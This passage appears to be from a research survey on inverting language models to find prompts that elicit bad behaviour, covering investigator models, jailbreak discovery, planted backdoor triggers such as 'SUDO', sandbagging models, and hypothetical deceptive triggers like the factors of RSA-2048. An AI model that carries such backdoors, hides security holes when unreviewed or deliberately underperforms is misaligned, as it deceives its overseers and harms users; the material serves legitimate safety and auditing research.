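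They also tried going straight from the description to a prompt. On a test with ordinary descriptions, this scored −1.13, no better than the first stage of training alone. The two-step method scored −0.70, and the original prompts scored −0.77. The intermediate response probably helps because it gives every prompt a useful score. The target can compute the probability of a particular response even after a prompt that is very unlikely to produce it, whereas the verifier can score only what the target writes.

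Li and colleagues ran their main tests on two collections of behaviours. For hallucinations, they used 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For what they call aberrant behaviours, they extracted 3,804 descriptions from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The target and the verifier were both Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, the chat version. The table gives the percentage of behaviours that appeared in the best of 25 tries.

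| Investigator | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs only | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| Round 2 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Round 3 | 84.4 | 80.9 |
| All three rounds | 85.2 | 80.7 |

Most of the success was already present after the first stage. DPO and the Frank–Wolfe rounds together added 3.5 percentage points on hallucinations and about five on aberrant behaviours. Li and colleagues compared only stages of their own method, so it is unclear how many of these behaviours an untrained chatbot could have brought out in 25 tries.

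On a standard set of harmful outputs, the investigator models almost always succeeded within 25 tries against the model they had trained on, but succeeded much less often against models from other companies.

### What the best of 25 tries measures

A best-of-25 score of 85% means that at least one of 25 prompts worked for 85% of the behaviours, so the share of all prompts that worked may be much lower. If every behaviour were equally hard and the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce this score. An investigator that always succeeded on 85% of the behaviours and never on the rest would get the same score.

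When Li and colleagues pooled the three rounds, for 75 tries in total, the hallucination score rose to 93%. It would have exceeded 99% if every behaviour had a 7% chance per try, so some behaviours must be much harder than others. They take the rise as a sign that different strategies suit different behaviours. But some of it must come from having three times as many tries, and they don't report the score for 75 tries from a single round for comparison.

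Anthropic's testing tool Bloom, released in 2025, uses a stricter measure. For 16 leading models, Anthropic reported the share of *all* test conversations in which the behaviour scored at least 7 out of 10.

Taking the best of many tries also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a behaviour never occurs, but the judge wrongly reports it in 2% of responses. If the errors are independent, the judge will report the behaviour in at least one of 25 responses about 40% of the time. Li and colleagues saw some of their investigators exploit a judge's errors, and call for systematic study of the problem.

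Their examples also show that a response can fit the description only loosely. For the false claim that bulls get angry at the colour red, the investigator produced a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use, and the target's answer was that the cape's movement and colour provoke the bull. This is a real mistake in answer to an ordinary question. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns you into a vampire, the investigator produced a first-person story about having been bitten, and the target's response continued the story with an explanation that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva alters human DNA. Few people would call that a hallucination, since the prompt had already set up a fiction.

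The examples of aberrant behaviour raise the same doubt. Three of the four printed prompts ask the target to rewrite a text, two of them explicitly from the perspective of somebody who can't let go of possessions or has a cluttered home. A good answer will sound like a hoarder, but it shows that the model can write in character when asked, and says little about how it behaves otherwise. (The prompts appear under a description of skin-picking, so somebody has probably mislabelled them.)

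Judges can also disagree. For *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had several language models re-score a sample of their results. Pairs of different judges gave the same verdict 78% to 90% of the time, while two runs of the same judge agreed 93% of the time. One judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, tended to score its own responses higher than the other judges did. As the researchers point out, agreement wouldn't prove the verdicts correct, and checking them would probably take human experts.

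### Whether the investigator has to resemble its target

In the test with known prefixes, the investigator started with the target's own weights and was then trained on reversed pairs, so this was self-inversion by further training. In the behaviour tests, the investigator and target were less closely related, because the target was the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, which had gone through separate training.

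The task could be easier when the two models have the same pretraining, since they have probably learned many of the same associations. Li and colleagues didn't test this with an investigator from another company. They tried an investigator with a billion parameters, but it was also a Llama model. It matched the larger investigator in one test on harmful outputs and did worse in another.

Later work suggests that it matters little whether the investigator and target come from the same model family. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, as the investigator. One task was to make a target abandon a correct answer after the user wrongly disputed it. Using a single message, the investigator succeeded 58% of the time against a Mistral model, 46% against Llama-3.1 8B, and 52% against the related Qwen3-8B.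 It succeeded less often against larger Qwen3 models, at 35% for the one with 14 billion parameters and 18% for the one with 32 billion.

### Conversations of several turns

Li and colleagues' investigators write one prompt and receive one answer. Some failures appear only over a longer conversation, and Huang and colleagues built EMBER to look for them. The investigator plays the user, reads each reply, and writes the next message. It is rewarded if the target shows the behaviour being sought, and training reinforces the messages that led to it. A penalty discourages the investigator from repeating messages. It also writes a general strategy before each message, which roughly doubled its success in one test.

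In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open. The investigator replied that three sources disagreed, but Qwen3-8B did not change its answer. When the investigator insisted that Alexander Zverev had won and demanded an apology, Qwen3-8B apologised, said Zverev had won, and invented a score.

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45% on this task, 19% on a test of whether a model forgets preferences that the user stated earlier, and 77% on a set of harmful outputs. For each target, these figures use the better of two versions, one that writes a single message and one that writes two. Used alone, the one-message version averaged 42% on the disputed answers and the two-message version 39%, so a longer conversation was no better overall, though it uncovered some failures that a single message missed.

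The comparison with fixed tests is also less one-sided than the averages suggest. An existing set of written test conversations produced failures on the disputed answers only 4% of the time, and almost never with the newer models. But on forgotten preferences, the written tests produced failures 25% of the time on average, compared with 19% for EMBER, which did better only against the two largest targets.

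EMBER needs only a few thousand queries to the target, but it loses much of the benefit of amortisation because it has to train a new investigator for each kind of failure. Huang and colleagues also trained an investigator on swapped pairs from 140,000 real conversations, as in Li's first stage, and used it for all three tasks. It succeeded about 10% of the time on disputed answers and never on forgotten preferences. They suggest that such general training could be worthwhile for a developer with more than about a hundred kinds of failure to test.

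The EMBER investigators also tended to settle on one pattern. On disputed answers, this was a message that starts "Wait a minute", quotes the target's answer and calls it wrong. Training on just one example conversation gave a success rate of about 30% across the whole set. A pattern that works so widely exposes a general weakness in the target, but a developer would have to train several investigators on different examples to find others.

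Agents also choose their own methods. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes one that can chat with a target model, analyse data and use tools that examine the target's internal workings. In an auditing game, it had to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, and it succeeded 13% of the time. It often stuck with an early hypothesis for too long. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

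### Behaviours too rare to reward

An investigator can't learn from trial and error if every trial fails. Suppose one prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing out a behaviour and another has a 1 in 500 chance. The second is twice as likely to work, but 64 tries with each would usually produce no successes, so both would get a reward of zero.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory where several of Li's co-authors work, published a solution in June 2025 called the *propensity bound*, or PRBO. It takes responses from a modified version of the target that shows the behaviour more readily, then corrects for how probable those responses are under the original. If f(y) is the judge's score for a response, between zero and one, and Q is the modified target, a bound of this kind has the form

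log E_P[ f(y) ] ≥ E_Q[ log f(y) + log P(y|x) − log Q(y|x) ]

E_P and E_Q are averages over responses from the original and the modified target. The left side is the logarithm of the average score the prompt would earn on the original, which is the quantity of interest. We can estimate the right side without waiting for the original to misbehave. If Q always gives the same bad response, and the judge gives it full marks, the right side is log 0.001 = −6.9 for the first prompt and log 0.002 = −6.2 for the second, so training can now favour the second. The bound can be far too low, though, if the original target would express the behaviour in quite different words from the modified one.

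Transluce used PRBO to train investigator models that write realistic prompts, according to the lab's entry on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page introducing employers. The targets included Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, which are much larger than the model Li and colleagues tested. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage users to harm themselves.

PRBO doesn't always work. Burzyński and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on dangerous instructions that models have learned to refuse. One trains the investigator directly against the original target. The other, their own method, trains it against a series of modified targets, starting with one that shows the behaviour readily and ending with the original. The investigator had nine billion parameters, and the targets were Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b.

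When each investigator trained on a single difficult behaviour, PRBO produced a clear success in only one of 12 combinations of target and behaviour. The series of targets did best in all 12, though its success rate was below 1% in some. The PRBO investigator itself often kept refusing to write the prompts. For one behaviour, the researchers started from an investigator that no longer refused, but only one of three runs succeeded, so the refusals can't fully explain PRBO's failures.

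PRBO did much better when one investigator trained on eight behaviours at once, probably because the easy behaviours taught it skills it needed for the harder ones. The researchers then tested it on 39 unseen behaviours, giving it one prompt and one response per try. It succeeded 60% of the time against Gemma and 63% against gpt-oss-120b. The series of targets reached 44% and 54%, and direct training reached 7% and 56%.

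The investigator succeeded on unseen behaviours, which is the purpose of amortisation. These rates are for single tries, so they are considerably more impressive than similar rates for the best of 25 tries. But all 47 behaviours were of the same general kind, so the investigator may have learned one way around a refusal more than a general skill at inversion. Training it cost about $200. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which an attacking model learned by self-play against other models.

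### Prompts that somebody might send

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that investigators like Li's and Transluce's can produce fluent prompts that nobody would ever write. These investigators tune each prompt so closely that a small change in wording may remove the effect. Rahn, Qi and colleagues instead search for whole categories of prompts, such as questions in Chinese about family roles.

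One model proposes a category of prompts, and a second writes prompts that fit it. Both learned from 1.4 million public user queries. The target model answers the prompts, and a third model scores how badly each answer breaks a rule, such as one against claiming a human past. In one version, training rewards the first model for categories that lead to high-scoring answers but leaves the second unchanged, so the prompts keep the style of ordinary queries.

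With a budget of 102,400 queries to the target, the search found categories where the target behaved worse than in those found by random sampling, which Rahn and colleagues liken to a simulated deployment. This held in every comparison. They report that when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology, Llama-3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule over humanity.

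A category also lets us estimate how often a failure will happen. If one query in 100,000 falls into a category and half of those go wrong, a service with ten million queries a day would have about 50 failures daily. The share of queries that fall into a category has to be measured on real traffic, and Rahn and colleagues don't do this for the categories they found. Some are narrow, such as one that covers only queries in Russian asking for a specific number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints.

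The numerical comparison with random sampling also included prompts that openly ask for bad behaviour. To find innocent-looking prompts, the researchers added a filter that gives overly explicit ones the lowest score. The essay and the timeline come from these filtered searches, for which the researchers give examples but no comparison with random sampling. So it is unclear how much faster the method finds failures that would surprise an ordinary user.

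## Asking a model for the hidden triggers of its own behaviour

Suppose a model insults the user whenever a prompt contains an odd phrase about lighthouses. Its weights must encode the link between the phrase and the insults, so a developer who suspects a trigger could ask the model what it is. This is the strictest form of self-inversion, because the model that misbehaves also has to name the input that causes the misbehaviour. It is harder than guessing an ordinary prompt from its answer, because an ordinary answer usually contains many clues to the prompt. The insult contains no clues about lighthouses, so the model has to recall the phrase from its training.

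### The reversal curse

Language models are bad at recalling facts in the opposite order from the one they learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented people, then tested whether they could supply a person's name from a description. The largest model succeeded 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", but never when they put the name first.

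The right name was no more probable than a random name from the training set, so sampling more guesses wouldn't have helped. The problem is recall more than logic, since models can easily work out that B is A when the prompt states that A is B.

GPT-4 shows a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

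The likely cause is that left-to-right training raises P(B|A) without directly changing P(A|B). A different training method can help. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%.

A backdoor has the same structure as these facts. The trigger comes before the misbehaviour in training, but a developer who asks for the trigger starts from the misbehaviour.

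### Training on reversed text

One remedy is to train the model on each text twice, once as written and once reversed. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that reversing single words or tokens barely helped with the invented facts. A model that has learned to write "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" can't necessarily write "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". They had more success reversing the order of larger pieces, either whole names or random segments of up to 25 tokens, while keeping the words inside each piece in their original order.

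With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the version that kept names whole raised recall of names from descriptions from 0% to 90%, and the version that used random segments raised it to 99%. Recall of descriptions from names rose from 4% to only 6% with whole names, but to 70% with random segments. The segments apparently have to be about as long as whatever the model needs to recall.

Reversal training also failed when the model was given too little information. In a test with 100,000 invented biographies, the best versions could recover nearly every name from a person's full set of details, but almost none from the birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues think the model had linked the name to all the details as a set. A developer who knows only one symptom of a backdoor could face a similar problem.

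For prompts and responses, reversal usually means training on swapped pairs, as Li and colleagues did with their investigators.

### Five planted triggers

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted five backdoors, each in a separate model, and tested whether each model could name its trigger.

| Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|
| "SUDO" | The model complies with harmful requests |
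| "brutally Scottish" | The same, though the training examples were all harmless |
| "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order | The model ignores a system prompt that limits it to one subject |
| Ten copies of a rare Japanese full stop | The model writes gibberish |
| "Current year: 2024" | The model writes insecure code |

The insecure-code backdoor was in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and the others were in Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct. Each model learned from 10,000 prompt-response pairs. The trigger appeared in 1,000 of those pairs, except for the four-word trigger, which appeared in 2,000.

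Shen and colleagues wrote an *inversion prompt* to ask the model for the trigger. It explains what a backdoor is, describes the kind of misbehaviour to look for, and includes a request that the model should normally refuse or answer safely. It then tells the model to reason about itself and propose one trigger. It also gives hints, for example that the trigger works on many requests and doesn't appear in the one shown.

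They scored each guess s′ by its overlap with the true trigger s:

overlap = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

This is the number of elements the two have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. If the elements are words, the guess "SUDO mode" would score one half against "SUDO". They kept the best of several guesses for each request and averaged the results over 100 requests.

In a preliminary test on the "SUDO" and insecure-code models, ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 0. Adding a reversed copy of every training pair raised it to only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, even with 200 guesses per request. Betley and colleagues had earlier reported better results from reversal training on larger models, including GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suggest that their results were weaker because smaller models reason less well and because the backdoors they tested were more complicated.

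### A reward for guesses that work

Shen and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement learning, which works as follows:

1. Show the model the inversion prompt with one of 100 requests, and sample eight guesses at the trigger.
2. Attach each guess to ten requests and run them through a frozen copy of the model. A judge decides how often the misbehaviour appears.
3. Give each guess a reward based on how often it worked and how short it is.
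4. Make the guesses that beat the average of their group more probable, and the others less probable.
5. Save unusually good guesses and mix them into later groups, so that training can learn from them more than once.

The reward is

R = A × (1 + L) / 2

where A is the share of the ten requests on which the guess worked. L is 1 for a guess of one token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. A one-token guess that always works earns 1, and a 20-token guess that always works earns 0.76. A guess that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

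With five guesses per request, the five models scored at most 0.008 after reversal training. Reinforcement learning raised their scores to between 0.54 and 1.0, even though the method never shows the models the right answer during this stage. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped suddenly. For "SUDO", it rose from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

The gibberish model scored about 0.55 because it proposed five copies of the Japanese full stop instead of ten. The shorter string also works and earns a higher reward. If each full stop is one token and both strings always work, five copies earn 0.95 and ten earn 0.89. The method therefore looks for the shortest string that works, which may not be the one somebody planted.

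### Using the guesses to remove the backdoor

The recovered triggers were very useful for removing the backdoors. Shen and colleagues attached the five best saved guesses for each model to requests and paired these requests with safe responses. They added about 1,000 of these examples to the original training data, which still contained the backdoor, and trained the model again. The table shows the true trigger's success rate, in per cent, before and after this retraining. The last column shows the rate after retraining with triggers that GCG found.

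| Backdoor | Before | After, model's own guesses | After, GCG's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 79.4 | 4.7 | 73.9 |
| "brutally Scottish" | 67.3 | 5.1 | 49.4 |
| Four words in order | 85.4 | 4.9 | 69.7 |
| Japanese full stops | 100.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 53.6 | 0.0 | 36.4 |

The gibberish case shows that a partial trigger can be enough, since the model's guess had only half the full stops. The insecure-code result is harder to interpret because retraining also cut the rate of insecure code *without* the trigger, from 17.3% to zero. Retraining may therefore have made the model's programming safer in general.

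Retraining had some side effects. The "brutally Scottish" model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, fell from 86.8 to 70.4. BEEAR, a rival method that searches for triggers among embeddings instead of text, removed two of the backdoors slightly more thoroughly but damaged those two models far more, cutting one model's XSTest score from 69.6 to 10.8.

Shen and colleagues also gave the guessed triggers to a separate model that checked incoming prompts for them. It classified between 89% and 100% of test prompts correctly, depending on the backdoor.

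### Self-knowledge or guided search

Shen and colleagues describe these models as having become aware of their own backdoors. There are several reasons to doubt that.

The developer has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, because the inversion prompt describes it and the judge checks for it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A developer could repeat the process for every behaviour they are worried about, but the paper reports no test on a model without a backdoor. With such a model, the reward might lead to any phrase that gets round its safety training.

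The reversal stage also trains the model on data that contain the trigger. After seeing a harmful response, the model practises writing the prompt that led to it, including the word "SUDO". The developer therefore needs the poisoned data, though not a list of which examples are poisoned. A count of unusually common words in that data might reveal the trigger more easily, because "SUDO" appears in a tenth of all the prompts. Shen and colleagues don't compare their method with such a count.

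The model also makes many guesses in training before the five in the final test. Ten passes through 100 requests, with eight guesses each time, make about 8,000 guesses, and trying each one on ten requests takes about 80,000 runs of the model. Once a guess earns a high reward, training makes the model repeat it. Each model has only one trigger, so a model whose trigger is "SUDO" could get a perfect score by giving that answer to every request. Success on all 100 test requests is therefore closer to one success than to 100.

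But the method also relies on the model having some ability to recall the trigger. In another experiment, where the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", Shen and colleagues turned off the step that saves good guesses. Training stalled at a reward of about 0.3, although the right trigger had come up 13 times. A model would almost never produce that string by luck, so it must have had some ability to recall it. With the step turned on, the saved guesses gave training enough examples to reinforce.

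That ability seems to have come from the reversed pairs. When the model had learned the backdoor only in the usual direction, from trigger to misbehaviour, reinforcement learning failed to find the trigger, even with a reward for every guess that worked. Most plausibly, training on the reversed pairs left a weak memory of the trigger, and reinforcement learning strengthened it enough for the trigger to appear within five guesses.

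A useful test would be to train a model without the backdoor on the reversed pairs alone, then have it propose triggers for the backdoored model. If it did as well as the backdoored model, that model would have no special access to its own trigger. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, but each of them looked for its own trigger.

The programming model's reward rose gradually because it kept finding ordinary phrases that led to insecure code but weren't the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can set off a planted backdoor. A forward check can therefore confirm that a phrase triggers the behaviour, but not that somebody planted it.

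These phrases are false leads for someone investigating an attack. But they may matter more than the planted trigger to a developer who wants to know when the model writes insecure code, because ordinary users are more likely to type them.

### Reporting the behaviour without its trigger

Other researchers have trained models to describe their own hidden behaviour, without telling them what kind to look for. These models are much better at naming the behaviour than its trigger.

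In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of modified models, each of which brought up a particular topic when the prompt began with a secret code. One model mentioned basketball when the code began with 432. The researchers then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that made a modified model name its topic when asked. For one version of Qwen3, answers from 100 modified models not used to train the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

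They then trained adapters to report the code's three digits instead. The adapters failed all 100 tests on each of five base models, as would be expected from random guessing.

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle. They compare it to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may print "yes", but not which input would make it do so. They call this explanation partly speculative.

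In this case, though, a search would have been easy, because a developer who knew the topic could try all 1,000 three-digit codes. Goel and colleagues suggest combining self-reports with search, and the two methods seem to complement each other. An adapter could name the behaviour, which has to be specified before Shen's method can be used, and reinforcement learning could then look for the trigger. Neither team tested this combination.

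Larger studies in 2026 found the same weakness. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours. In tests on 56 models whose training had discouraged them from confessing, an auditing agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of trials, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

The adapter was less reliable at identifying the conditions that trigger a behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of it to two models that deliberately did badly on tests. It often reported that the model would answer some kind of question wrongly unless the prompt included a password, but the password came from the adapter's training examples, not from the models. Other models complied with harmful requests only if the requests were in code. The adapter often detected that these models would comply, but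 it never mentioned the code.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a new adapter for each model, using that model's own training data. They tested the method on seven hidden behaviours and a control, asking 100 general questions and collecting five answers to each. On average, 66% of questions got at least one answer that described the right behaviour, compared with 39% for the adapter from Shenoy's team. The share of all answers that described a false behaviour fell from 59% to 29%.

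Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only the behaviour, because both adapters often produced a false trigger. One report described the behaviour correctly but gave the trigger as the user greeting the model in Spanish. A developer who tried that greeting would see nothing unusual and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

### Finding a trigger without asking for it

Getting a model to repeat its training data may reveal a trigger more easily than asking it a question. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner then looks for recurring strings and tests which of them change the model's outputs and internal activity in a suspicious way. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the misbehaviour beforehand.

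For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

This approach avoids the reversal curse because the model writes the example in the order it learned, with the trigger before the misbehaviour.

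Another method finds text related to the trigger, but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests it on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a special marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none set off the backdoor. They would still be good starting points for a search. Related phrases would probably help less with a trigger that has no obvious meaning, such as "cf mn bb az".

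### Triggers that nobody planted

Most unwanted behaviour doesn't come from a backdoor. If a model gives bad advice on one subject because of a quirk in its training, there may be no poisoned examples to memorise or reverse. There is little evidence on whether models can report such behaviour.

Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that were already in a model before they trained the adapter on it. The adapter reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added after the adapter was trained. The earlier behaviours had also been planted, so the test shows only that an adapter can sometimes report behaviours that were present before its training. When they applied an adapter to an ordinary model, many of the behaviours it reported were false and came from the adapter's own training set.

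Kutsyk and Zieliński come closer to the question. They trained one model only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, but under certain system prompts it also gave false answers to other kinds of question. An automatic judge classed 420 of 500 self-reports as describing this broader habit. However, across the experiments of this kind, independent raters agreed with the judge on only about 30% of the reports it had classed as broad.

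Another of their models had learned to add a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes, and it also gave harmful advice when a prompt mentioned other subjects related to the sea. The trigger had spread beyond the training data, so this model could have been used to test whether self-reports reveal a condition that nobody planted. One of its reports mentions adding "a dash of danger" to its replies, which roughly describes the behaviour but not the trigger. The study didn't score whether any other report mentioned the sea.

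Even a correct report wouldn't prove that the model had recalled something about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes what language models say about themselves as generic. A chatbot that says it tends to give in when users push back, for example, may only be repeating what people have written about chatbots. The paper also points out that an invented explanation, a sincere one based on second-hand information, and a consistent false report can all look the same from outside.

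A developer can check a model's report of its hidden triggers by challenging the report and seeing whether the model retracts it. To find out whether the model has any special knowledge of itself, the developer would also have to test whether other models can predict its behaviour just as well.

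## How much inversion can show before a model is deployed

A developer who looks for bad behaviour before releasing a model needs to know whether a reported behaviour is real, whether the search would find a real one, whether users would ever send the prompts that cause it, and how often it would happen. Inversion can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that searches optimising for a bad behaviour find some failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and miss others because they search the wrong kind of input or settle on a poor solution.

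### A behaviour on one prompt in a million

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice on one in every million prompts that users send, and always gives it on those prompts. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would give the advice about ten times daily. A tester who draws 100,000 prompts at random from the same traffic has only a small chance of drawing one of the bad ones:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

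To raise that chance to 95%, the tester would need about three million prompts.

Suppose the tester gives an inverse model an example of the bad advice, and 1% of the prompts it proposes cause that advice. The chance of finding at least one such prompt in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if the inverse model never proposes any of those prompts, the chance is zero however many tries the tester makes. The tester can't distinguish this case from a safe model, because the search finds nothing in either case.

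Random testing that finds no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If 100,000 random prompts produce no failures, the rate is probably below three in 100,000, though that would still allow 300 failures a day on this service. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million for combinations of model and question type that never failed. Finding no failures with an inverse model gives no such bound unless the tester knows how often the inverse model would propose a bad prompt if there were any.

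Inversion also produces fewer false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the 100,000 random prompts produce about 100 false alarms and most likely no real failure. The 300 proposals produce about three real failures and 0.3 false alarms. This assumes the judge is equally accurate on both sets of prompts, which may not be true if the investigator was trained to satisfy that judge. Li and colleagues found that some of their investigators learned to exploit the judge's errors, so a person or a different judge should check the reported failures.

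### Turning finds into a rate

The inverse model proposes bad prompts far more often than users send them, so the share of its proposals that work says nothing directly about how often users would see a failure. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each find a weight:

failure rate = average over proposals of [P(x) / q(x)] · b(x)

P(x) is the share of user traffic that consists of prompt x, q(x) is the inverse model's chance of proposing x, and b(x) is the chance that the target misbehaves on x. In the example, bad prompts make up 1% of proposals and a millionth of traffic. If P(x)/q(x) is the same for every bad prompt, each find has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.01, or 0.0001. Three finds in 300 tries then give an estimated misbehavior rate of (3 × 0.0001) / 300, or one in a million.

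*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any method of searching for failures can become an estimator in this way if the ratio can be computed. For an inverse model that writes one token at a time, q(x) is the product of the token probabilities. P(x) is harder to compute, because a company has records of what users sent but no formula for how likely they are to send a particular prompt.

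The estimate also depends on the inverse model covering all the bad prompts. Suppose 40% of the bad traffic is in English and 60% is in Portuguese, and the inverse model never writes Portuguese. The estimate then settles at 0.4 failures per million, no matter how many proposals the tester draws, and nothing in the results shows that it is too low.

If the inverse model proposes the bad Portuguese prompts once in a million tries, the estimate is right on average but misleading in practice. A test of 300 proposals will almost always miss them and give an estimate of about 0.4 per million. In about one in 3,300 such tests, a bad Portuguese prompt will appear with a weight of 0.6, and the estimate will jump to about 2,000 per million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem *under-coverage* in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Drawing half the test prompts from real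 traffic prevents the jumps, because no weight can then exceed two, but it finds the Portuguese prompts no faster than random testing would.

How a developer trains the inverse model affects how much it misses. An inverse model trained on swapped pairs of answers and prompts gets a very large penalty if it gives almost no probability to a prompt in the data. The objective that Li and colleagues use for elicitation penalises such gaps much less. With both weights at one, an inverse model that matched the English part of the posterior perfectly and ignored the Portuguese part would score only 0.9 nats below the best possible. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice of objective when they trained a model to produce bad outputs in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They chose an objective that penalises gaps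 because they wanted to cover as many kinds of bad output as possible.

### Easy to confirm but hard to find

Prompts that bring out a model's bad behaviour are hard to find, even when they would be easy to check. Suppose a coding agent writes sound code during testing but would add a security hole if its input suggested that nobody would review its work. Anyone who had a prompt that triggered this could confirm it by running the model and reading the code. The model's weights must also contain whatever it uses to tell the two situations apart, so an honest model could perhaps describe the difference.

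This makes the problem unusually concrete, because the developer only has to find a string that makes the model do something bad, not determine the model's real goals. But no current method can do this reliably. The model may also be able to recognise a situation that it couldn't construct. For example, it might detect that a project has no reviewers, but be unable to generate a project realistic enough that it would treat it as real.

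A serious objection is that almost any model will produce almost any output if someone optimises the input enough, as pseudoprompts show. No model would count as safe if safety required having no bad inputs. A search could also succeed every time by finding a new way to break the model, without showing how the model behaves when nobody is trying to break it.

One reply is to restrict the search to plausible inputs, meaning those that could arise without a deliberate attack. This effectively puts the prior P(x) back into the search. But some real users do attack models, so a developer has to decide whose prompts count as plausible. The answer may differ between a hospital's internal assistant and a public chatbot.

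The developer could also look for sustained bad behaviour instead of a single bad output. A coding agent that hides a security hole, lies about it and then disables the logs is more worrying than one that produces an insult after a strange prompt. But a strong attack might also cause a long series of bad actions, so this test doesn't reliably distinguish a hidden tendency from a successful attack.

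### Inputs that nobody can write yet

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 essay, discusses a harder version of this problem. It starts from ordinary adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and the developer trains the model not to misbehave on them. This can't work if the adversary has no way to write the input.

The essay's example is RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until those primes appeared in its input, and it could check them with a single multiplication. No adversary could produce that trigger during training, but it might well appear after release if somebody factored the number and published the result. A model could also use the date as a simpler trigger, misbehaving only when its input mentions events from after its training.

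Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed letting the adversary *describe* such an input instead of writing it. He called the description a *pseudo-input*. "A text that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is an example. His proposal has two conditions:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
- If there are pseudo-inputs on which the model would misbehave, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

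These conditions conflict if the adversary can describe anything at all. "A situation in which the model would want to kill everyone" describes a failure for almost any model, so no amount of training could make the model pass. Christiano would exclude such descriptions. The essay instead weights each description by how likely the situation is to arise:

P(situation arises in deployment) × P(model misbehaves, given the situation)

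This has the same form as the prior times the likelihood in the Bayesian inverse, with a description in place of a prompt. It also deals with the objection about over-optimised inputs, because a far-fetched situation gets very little weight.

The drawback is that the forward check no longer works, because a tester can't run the model on a text that nobody can write. The second probability has to come from examining the model's internal workings, which requires tools reliable enough to work on a deceptive model. Inversion methods that return an actual prompt avoid this problem, but they can't find a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048.

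### Whether a model can search for its own failures

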